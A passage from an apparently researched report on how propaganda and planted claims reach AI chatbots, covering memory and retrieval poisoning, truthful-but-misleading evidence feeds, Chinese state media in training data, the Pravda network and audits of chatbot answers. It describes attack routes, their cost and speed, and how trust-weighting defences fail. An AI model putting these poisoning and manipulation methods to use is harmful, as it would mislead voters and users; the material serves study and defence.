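where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted content. To outrank one of the user's own memories, an untrusted one therefore needs a lead in similarity of more than

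0.7 × w_t / w_s

At the default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, the required lead is 0.175. The false memories had a lead of about 0.32, so the defence only raised accuracy from 30% to 31.7%. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increased the required lead to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%, which is still far below the original 85%.

The higher weight sharply reduced accuracy when the true evidence had arrived through the untrusted channel. Karunanidhi built another version of the test with only this kind of evidence and no false memories. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the ranking shut out the evidence for every question, though the assistant said that it did not know in most of these cases.

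The research agents face the same trade-off when they ignore pages that users can write on. Nearly everything an assistant could remember about the Eastmere barrier would come from the web, including the engineers' account. A strong penalty on web content would therefore remove both the opponent's story and the evidence against it.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the fetched material can be untrusted, but has not tested a limit. A limit of three items in 15 would have let in all the false memories in this experiment, so a useful limit would have to be stricter.

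### How the routes compare with training

| | Text planted for training | Page planted for retrieval | Entry planted in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, until a new model comes out | An hour to several days in the live tests | The user's next related question |
| Cost | About 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments, by one estimate | One blog post, or $14 for 13 posts | One click by the user |
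| Who is affected | Anyone who asks, even without a web search | Anyone whose search brings up the page | One user, or those who share the memory |
| Persistence | Until further training weakens it or a new model replaces it | While the page is up, and sometimes for days afterwards | Until somebody deletes the entry |
| Removal | The developer has to retrain the model | The website deletes the page, or the developer blocks it | The user or developer deletes the entry |

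Deleting a page does not immediately remove its influence. Liu, Hong and colleagues took down all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the made-up concept on each of the next four days, after which the experiment ended. Deletion is still much quicker than waiting for a new model. A memory entry is the easiest to delete, but the user has to know it exists.

Retrieval is the better route for someone trying to influence a vote next month. But it leaves more evidence, since the answer often links to the planted page and a careful voter can see who wrote it. A model that learned the claim in training can state it without a source.

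### True posts that lead to a false conclusion

In the attacks described so far, somebody plants a false statement or an instruction. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead models using only true statements in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. Suppose a feed truthfully tells a voter in Eastmere that a storm hit a foreign town in 2019, that the town's barrier was closed for repairs that year, and that insurers paid for flood damage there. The voter might well conclude that the barrier collapsed, though the repairs were routine and the flood came from a river on the other side of town.

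The researchers took 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, a system built on GPT-4.1-mini selected true reports about the event and arranged them into a short feed that suggested the rumour without stating it. One feed about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. A model that read it concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

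Each model first summarised the feed without knowing the rumour, then said whether the feed supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The acceptance rate was still above 50% with a majority vote of five runs, and also when another model reviewed the five reports alongside the feed. The five reports all came from the same feed, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

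These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. The models saw only posts chosen to mislead them, and the researchers asked them about the rumour directly. Some of the rumours were unverified and could have been true, so a model that accepted one had misjudged the evidence but was not always wrong about the facts. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were also well behind the best available in late 2026.

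To find out which posts did the work, Hu and colleagues turned to six open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's "belief" as the natural logarithm of the odds that it would answer TRUE when asked about the rumour:

belief = ln(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE))

They showed each post to the model on its own and picked the one that raised this number most. Then they deleted that post from the full feed and compared the effect with that of deleting another post at random. This part of the study used 223 feeds, chosen because the attack had already worked on a reference model.

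On average, deleting the key post lowered belief by 2.73 more than deleting a random one, which divides the odds by about 15. A model that was 90% sure of the rumour would drop to about 37%. But the answer changed from TRUE to something else in only 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for random deletions. One possible reason is that many models started out nearly certain. Dividing the odds by 15 only lowers a model's belief from 99.9% to 98.5%.

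The key post also had little effect outside its own feed. When the researchers inserted such posts into ordinary reporting about the same event, average belief rose by only 0.08, which could have been chance. Much of the effect therefore comes from the surrounding posts, and there is usually no single harmful post for a moderator to remove.

Fact-checking each post cannot catch this kind of attack, because every post passes. The reader supplies the false connection, such as the step from "closed for repairs" to "collapsed". A checker would have to ask whether the posts together establish the conclusion, and what the person who selected them left out. Looking for unusually influential posts does not help much either, because in invented worlds where the researchers knew every fact, feeds that proved their conclusion produced similar patterns of influence.

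Their own defence warns the model when a feed strongly promotes a claim but no single post proves it. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary ones. Giving four models the warning and the option to answer "uncertain" improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But good evidence for a true claim is often spread across several posts. When the same system built feeds around true claims, only 38.8% contained a post that proved the claim alone, so the defence would probably warn about most of those feeds too.

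### How a misled answer can become training text

After a chatbot repeats a planted claim, someone may publish its answer. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that no other scientists have reviewed. They thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated outright in at least one that it was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

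A peer-reviewed paper then cited the made-up disease as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that this citation made chatbots treat the disease as even more credible. She attributes the case mainly to training data from Common Crawl. But the chatbots picked up the story within a few months, which suggests that web search was at least partly responsible. The published accounts do not separate the effects of web search from those of training data.

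Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated the publishing part of this loop. Four models wrote short articles about 12 factual subjects over five rounds, from source material in which the false version outnumbered the true one three to one. From the third round on, the simulation had two versions for each model. In one, the source material included the model's own earlier articles, and in the other, it included more outside text instead.

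By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were fed back to the models, compared with 85 when they were not. But only 14 endorsed the claim when earlier articles were fed back, compared with 22 otherwise. The models had started to write that some people said the claim was true, which still passed it on. Removing the false detail from the earlier articles made little difference on these subjects because the outside material still contained it. The differences are small, and no model was retrained.

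A real crawler could collect such articles for the next round of pretraining. If a resident of Eastmere asks a chatbot about the barrier and puts the answer in a local newsletter, the claim has an honest author and no visible link to the opponent. A developer who gives less weight to anonymous comments would have no reason to distrust the newsletter, and blocking the opponent's original page would not remove the claim from the newsletter.

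## State-made text in training data: what has been measured

The experiments so far used text that researchers had planted. Governments publish far more text than any experimenter could, and crawlers have been collecting it for years. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text already affects what chatbots tell people. Outsiders cannot inspect or repeat the training of a commercial model, so the researchers ran six smaller studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

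### Official wording in an open training set

The researchers first needed text they could trace to the Chinese government. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from central authorities, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They call this material state-coordinated media.

The researchers then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set of cleaned Common Crawl text with duplicates removed. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. One research assistant who checked pairs just above the cut-off judged that 85.6% involved copying, and another judged that 94.8% did.

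About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, matched official wording. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues describe 1.64% as about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because they counted copied state text wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they matched the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way in a supplementary test, Wikipedia's share rose from 0.04% to 0.13%, and the ratio fell to about 12.

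Only about 12% of the matching documents came from government or news sites that the researchers could identify. Most of the others repeated a passage of official language among other material. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore still collect most of the state text.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Companies may filter their data differently from the creators of CulturaX, so the researchers also looked for traces of state text in commercial models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if matching the model's ending to the real one required changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

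The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. This is evidence that the models were not simply guessing the endings of formulaic political slogans they had never seen.

The models' training data very probably included this wording. The test cannot show how much state text the data contained, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise. It also does not show any effect on the models' opinions, since a model that can finish a party slogan might still criticise the party.

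### Training a model on scripted news

To measure an effect on answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- random web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated material

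The researchers tuned every version of the model on the same English example answers, then asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. An unchanged model would be judged more favourable 50% of the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

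The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on random web pages answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The two sets of news articles covered similar subjects, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference between those two answers.

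The score measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The test conditions also increased the state text's effect. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text, and the new articles came last, when training text tends to have the most influence. In a commercial model's training data, they would be mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but translating the example answers into Chinese before tuning weakened the effect. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning removes much of a planted preference, and it suggests that extensive post-training in Chinese could reduce the slant further.

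The slant also carried over to answers to questions in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. It was weaker in less similar languages. If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

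The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that readers could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

When a language model judged answers to a different set of questions, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. It was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, so better models were not less slanted. On Britain and the United States, neither language produced clearly more favorable answers, so the models were not simply more favorable to every government in Chinese. Their Chinese answers did tend to be more favorable to Russia and North Korea. This is roughly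 what influence from Chinese state media would look like, because it also defends other authoritarian governments.

The researchers then found the same pattern using 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. This is useful evidence about the third link because the questions were in ordinary language and contained no secret trigger.

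Questions about Chinese politics are fairly rare in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. In roughly 30% of those, or about one in 200 Chinese-language conversations, users sought information or an opinion. In nearly half of the political requests, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and a slant in that text could reach people who never used the chatbot.

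### State control or ordinary patriotism

The comparison of Chinese and English answers cannot separate the influence of state media from two other explanations. People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whether or not the government tells them to, so a model trained on Chinese travel pages and family blogs might sound patriotic without any propaganda in its training data. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese than in English.

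The study of other countries is a partial test of whether ordinary patriotism explains the Chinese result. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that the country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. For each country, they asked about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. If patriotism were the explanation, answers in Swedish should favour Sweden about as much as answers in Turkmen favour Turkmenistan.

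In countries with a less free press, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable or slightly less so. The researchers found similar results with other measures of media freedom. The pattern also held when they compared the national language with Spanish instead of English, and in most models when they compared it with Chinese.

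When models were asked about the United States in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared. So models' answers in the language of a country with a controlled press do not seem to be favorable to every government.

The result is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom could differ from the Nordic countries in other ways, such as how much text they have online or how citizens talk about politics. A strong correlation also wouldn't show which part of state control is responsible. Censorship removes criticism, so text from a forum that never copies official articles may still give a model a favourable picture of the government.

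This makes the training experiment's result for random web pages hard to interpret. Those pages made Llama 2 somewhat more favourable even though the researchers had removed the matching state text. The cause could be ordinary patriotism or the absence of criticism that censors had removed, and no large body of uncensored text from mainland China exists for comparison. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control best explains all six together. State control probably explains part of the slant, but the studies do not establish how much.

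### Influence without an attacker

The researchers believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, so newspapers published nearly all of them before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The government wanted to influence their readers. Developers then collected the text because it was plentiful and free, while many independent publishers were putting their work behind paywalls or suing AI companies for using it. The text can change a model even if nobody published it for that purpose, so it does not count as poisoning in the usual sense.

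Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal on a subject, repeats the same wording, and uses a language with little other text online and few speakers elsewhere. Institutions other than governments could also meet these conditions, and the text need not be false. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health bodies also influence models' answers in their own languages.

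An institution's influence on a foreign company's model also differs from a government's power over companies at home. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company that the Chinese government regulates, answered 99% of the researchers' questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did.

### The replication on newer models

The researchers ran the original audits between November 2023 and February 2025. In 2026 they repeated several of the audits on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every new model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, shows that answers in the national language remain more favourable where the press is less free.

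The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. Part of this increase may come from changes to the test (see *Memorization Evidence*). The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment and allowed them up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also began counting a match anywhere in the answer, which gives longer answers more chances to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within the same model is more reliable, because both were tested the same way, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

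### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to get state-made text into AI training data, which Chinese state media seems to have done by accident. The French agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign information operations, described the network in February 2024. Its sites publish no original writing and automatically copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram.

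The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites in the network described in its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives a count of 150, which includes about 40 Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine. The American Sunlight Project treats a set of sites aimed at places in Ukraine as a separate part of a larger network, which may explain much of the difference.

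To estimate the network's output, the group counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours. The average was 213.4 per site. There are about 182.5 two-day periods in a year, so the total would be

213.4 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million articles a year

The group's own figure is more than 3.6 million. Both numbers are rough because one Serbian-language site published over half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million. But the sample also left out some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

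Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X all followed one another and had about 20 followers each.

The sites also have no search function, their pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. The American Sunlight Project contrasted them with the clear, easy-to-use website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It reasoned that people who wanted human readers would have made better sites and advertised them, so the main audience was probably software, such as the crawlers that gather text for search engines and language models. The network also began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

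The group named this technique "LLM grooming". The term now usually means publishing text in bulk for language models to absorb. It describes the publisher's purpose and does not imply that any model has changed. EU DisinfoLab, which hosted a talk by Sophia Freuden, says she was the report's primary author.

The evidence about that purpose is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project offers two other explanations, and notes that all three could be true. The network's operators might be trying to fill the internet with their claims, so that people find them in search results or on Wikipedia. Or they might want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim seem more believable. Attracting search crawlers would serve either aim, so the sites' attempts to attract them are weak evidence of an interest in chatbots. Low readership is better evidence, but it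 could also mean that the operation is failing or that its managers are paid by the article.

The best-known figure about the network comes from NewsGuard, which reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The figure is disputed, and it measures only the chatbots' answers, not how the claims got into them.

### Looking for propaganda in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched the archive itself for the network's pages and published the results in April 2026 as *Pravda in the pipeline*. DFRLab found that the number of archived articles from the English-language site rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

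Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items. Even if all 40,000 articles had been in one release, they would have made up 0.002% of it. The articles far outnumber the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in laboratory models, but many other sources cover the war in Ukraine.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had absorbed propaganda. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had been through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it reproduced the rest. They could not test the Pravda articles properly, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. They tried older material instead:

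| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article alleging US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News sites from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media | Pages without their articles | No |
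| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles were missing because, like the advertisements in Graf and colleagues' study, they appear only after a browser runs a program. A government could therefore spend heavily on a network of websites and get nothing into the archive if its pages load this way.

DFRLab says the Doppelgänger result suggests that archived text may never reach a model, since developers filter what they use. That is quite possible, but failure to reproduce an article is weak evidence that a model was never trained on it. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with 6 billion parameters could reproduce only about 1% of its training data. Larger models memorise more. Repetition also makes text more likely to be memorised, which may be why the much-copied RT article was reproduced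 so clearly.

### From presence to changed answers

A model that has memorized an RT article, and can reproduce it from the first sentence, might still not repeat the biological weapons story when asked an ordinary question about Ukraine. Its training data may also include articles that debunk the story, and it may have learned that RT spreads it. Post-training could make the model more likely to include this context in its answer.

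DFRLab nevertheless argues that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The argument is strongest for data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, and for languages with little text online. A few tens of thousands of pages seem unlikely to have much effect on English answers about the war in general. The pages' share of the text about a particular claim is more informative than their total number, but DFRLab did not measure that share.

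The evidence on Chinese state media is stronger because the researchers also measured models' answers, and the training experiment shows that such text can change them. But that experiment trained a small open model on the scripted articles, and the researchers don't know which articles went into the commercial models they audited. The most direct test would be to train two large models on the same data, except with the state text removed for one, and ask both the same questions. Waight and colleagues say that training many models from scratch would be prohibitively expensive, but a large developer might be able to afford two.

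A cheaper test might be possible for the Pravda network. Researchers could take open models trained on data from before and after its pages spread through Common Crawl, turn off web search, and ask about claims that appear almost nowhere else. If the newer models repeated those claims and the older ones did not, training data would be the likely source. The models would differ in other ways, so the researchers would also need to ask about similar false claims that the network had never published.

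## Audits of how often chatbots repeat propaganda

Propaganda in a model's training data may never reach the model's users. Auditors check whether it does by asking chatbots questions and counting the answers that repeat a false claim. Published rates for pro-Russian claims range from about 5% to about 70%. The auditors asked very different questions and counted different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

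### NewsGuard's 15 false stories

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It used three kinds of question about each story. An "innocent" question asked for the facts, and a "leading" one assumed the story was true. A "malign" one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting around its safeguards.

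Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it, and 18% did neither, sometimes because the chatbot said it lacked the context to judge. The analysts counted an answer as misinformation if it stated the claim confidently or with only a general caution.

One of the questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in the country, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. The question assumes the ban happened, which makes that mistake more likely. But four chatbots also answered incorrectly when asked a neutrally worded question, whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

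The 450 answers concern only 15 stories, so they are weaker evidence than 450 independent answers would be. If every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. If all 30 answers about a story were always the same, the audit would amount to 15 observations, with a margin of about 24 points. The real margin is between these two.

NewsGuard pooled the results and did not publish all its questions, so readers cannot tell how much of the 34% came from malign prompts. McKenzie Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI, told DW that malign prompts drew more false claims but that the other two kinds also drew some. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malign prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but a propagandist who asks for a false story is not misled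 by it, so those answers provide little evidence about the third link, in which the claim reaches people who did not ask for it.

Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched a product that supplies AI companies with data for blocking foreign propaganda. This makes independent audits more valuable, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

### Much lower rates from plainer questions

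On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They used the ordinary web versions, which can search the internet. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five concerned details that the researchers had found only in Pravda stories. The researchers ran each question four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern:

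13 questions × 4 chatbots × 4 runs × 2 cities = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one said that Pravda was known for disinformation.

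Several differences in method probably lowered the rate. The researchers asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" where NewsGuard had asked why he did (*Full list of prompts and an example of a request*). They also asked no malign questions, and in every prompt they told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no".

The audit also took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its debunks, so the chatbots could find them by then. NewsGuard gives timing as one reason attempts to repeat its audits get different results. When a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of the same stories later that year, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers, according to UTS (2025). But timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Pravda network had been spreading the 15 stories over almost three years, and some were probably old when NewsGuard tested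 them.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they reason, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. All 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions, for which a web search turns up little else.

The explanation is plausible, but this audit gives it only modest support. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* shows that the 34 citations came from five combinations of a question and a chatbot. Copilot, for example, cited Pravda in all eight runs of three questions. There were 52 possible combinations, 12 of which involved a well-known claim. Five combinations chosen at random would include none of those 12 about a quarter of the time. The researchers report a statistically significant association between the citations and narrow questions,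 but repeated runs that give nearly the same answer add little independent evidence.

The chatbot that cited Pravda most did not make the most mistakes. The published percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Explaining why chatbots cite Pravda therefore would not explain most of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out that the chatbots made up some of these answers, but they think this unlikely because different chatbots went wrong on the same questions.

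### Whether somebody fills the gaps on purpose

The best reply from those who see deliberate manipulation is that propagandists exploit data voids. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) makes this argument and adds that propagandists can create a void by inventing something nobody else has written about. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainians. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Since no reliable page connected that name with Ukraine, the false story was the only account available, and several chatbots repeated it. The same chatbots did well on the Bucha massacre, which the world's press had covered in detail. Only the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek failed to identify it as a Russian atrocity.

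Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure claims. They point out that Pravda's sites copy and translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

That is reasonable evidence about how the network chooses its material, but a network that republishes everything will fill some voids without aiming at them. The people who invented the Danish pilot had already chosen an obscure subject. The test for grooming also seems too strict. Planted text should take effect first where it has the least competition, so successful grooming could also produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. An article in Riddle similarly concludes that their findings and NewsGuard's do not contradict each other.

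A chatbot may repeat a claim because of a data void even when somebody published the claim to groom chatbots, and only evidence about the publisher can establish that motive. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist has the ambition, but it is poor evidence of success. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

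Sadeghi also reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated false Russian claims, now from other unreliable sites. An auditor who counted only Pravda links would have wrongly recorded an improvement. The network's material can also reach chatbots through more reputable pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's sites.

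### An audit with nearly 90,000 answers

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier audits for asking too few questions and not explaining how they chose them. Their software writes questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. It also checks whether each answer agrees with a propaganda narrative, gives the Kremlin's view without correcting it, or cites a known propaganda outlet.

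The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. The software asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative even when the question came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. Greene and Shapiro add in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that more than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

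| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Greene and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | Analysts, from a catalogue of false claims | Researchers, who took five of them from NewsGuard | Software, from propaganda and news |
| Number of questions | 45 | 13 | 6,000 |
| Chatbots or models | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Web sources in the answers | From eight of the ten | Yes, on request | Yes, in some answers |
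| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it confidently or with only a caution | Confirming it | Agreeing with a propaganda narrative |
| Who judged | Analysts | Researchers | Software |
| Rate | 34% | 5% | Below 10% on propaganda questions, lower on ordinary ones |

An audit could have rated Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT the safest, depending on what it measured. Gemini cited no Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

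Greene and Shapiro's results are the best available estimate of how leading models handle the war in Ukraine, because chance has little effect on a sample of 90,000 answers. But if the software tends to overlook subtle agreement with propaganda, a large sample will not correct that error. An average can also hide a brief but serious failure. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

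### How the questions determine the rate

Suppose a chatbot has picked up the false story that a flood barrier like Eastmere's collapsed in 2019. How often it repeats the story depends on the question. Two auditors and the town's voters each ask it 100 questions, in different proportions (all the numbers are invented):

| Question | Chance of repeating the story | Auditor A | Auditor B | Voters |
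|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the arguments for and against the barrier? | 2% | 0 | 80 | 97 |
| Did a barrier of this design collapse in 2019? | 20% | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Why did the barrier collapse in 2019? | 60% | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected answers repeating the story** | | **36** | **5.6** | **2.9** |

Auditor A's figure is 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.6 = 36, and auditor B's is 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.6. Both measured the same chatbot correctly, but they could still publicly disagree about whether it spreads propaganda.

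Neither figure matches what voters see. About two thirds of the false answers they get come from the first question because nearly everyone asks it, even though it has the lowest rate. A voter who asks why the barrier collapsed has already heard the story, so the rate on ordinary questions matters most to a campaign that wants to reach new people. A small change in that rate could outweigh a large change in the others.

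An audit by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a similar effect in real chatbots. ISD put 300 queries about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, varying the wording but not the topics (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% when the user demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

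Those figures are counts of cited sources, and a chatbot can cite a state broadcaster to contradict it. FDD (2026), an audit from an American think tank, also counted citations, partly because there is no universal standard for measuring bias. Citations are easier to count, but counting them misses claims that a chatbot repeats without giving a source. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers did not link to a Pravda story.

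Even a careful count of false claims misses some kinds of slant. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can look neutral on ordinary accuracy measures yet consistently lean towards one side in how they frame the war or name places.

### Audits from 2026 that found trouble

The highest rates come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which looked only for data voids by asking about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers.

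The answers counted as repeating a claim varied widely. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes in one of its answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Counting only those answers lowers the rates to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These rates are still high, but GDI had chosen subjects on which a chatbot was likely to fail.

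Mistral also answered inconsistently. When the researchers asked it about Volnoye eight times, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating plainly that it had happened, so an auditor who asks only once could record either answer.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the foundation as a fake human rights group set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. Both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from five companies.

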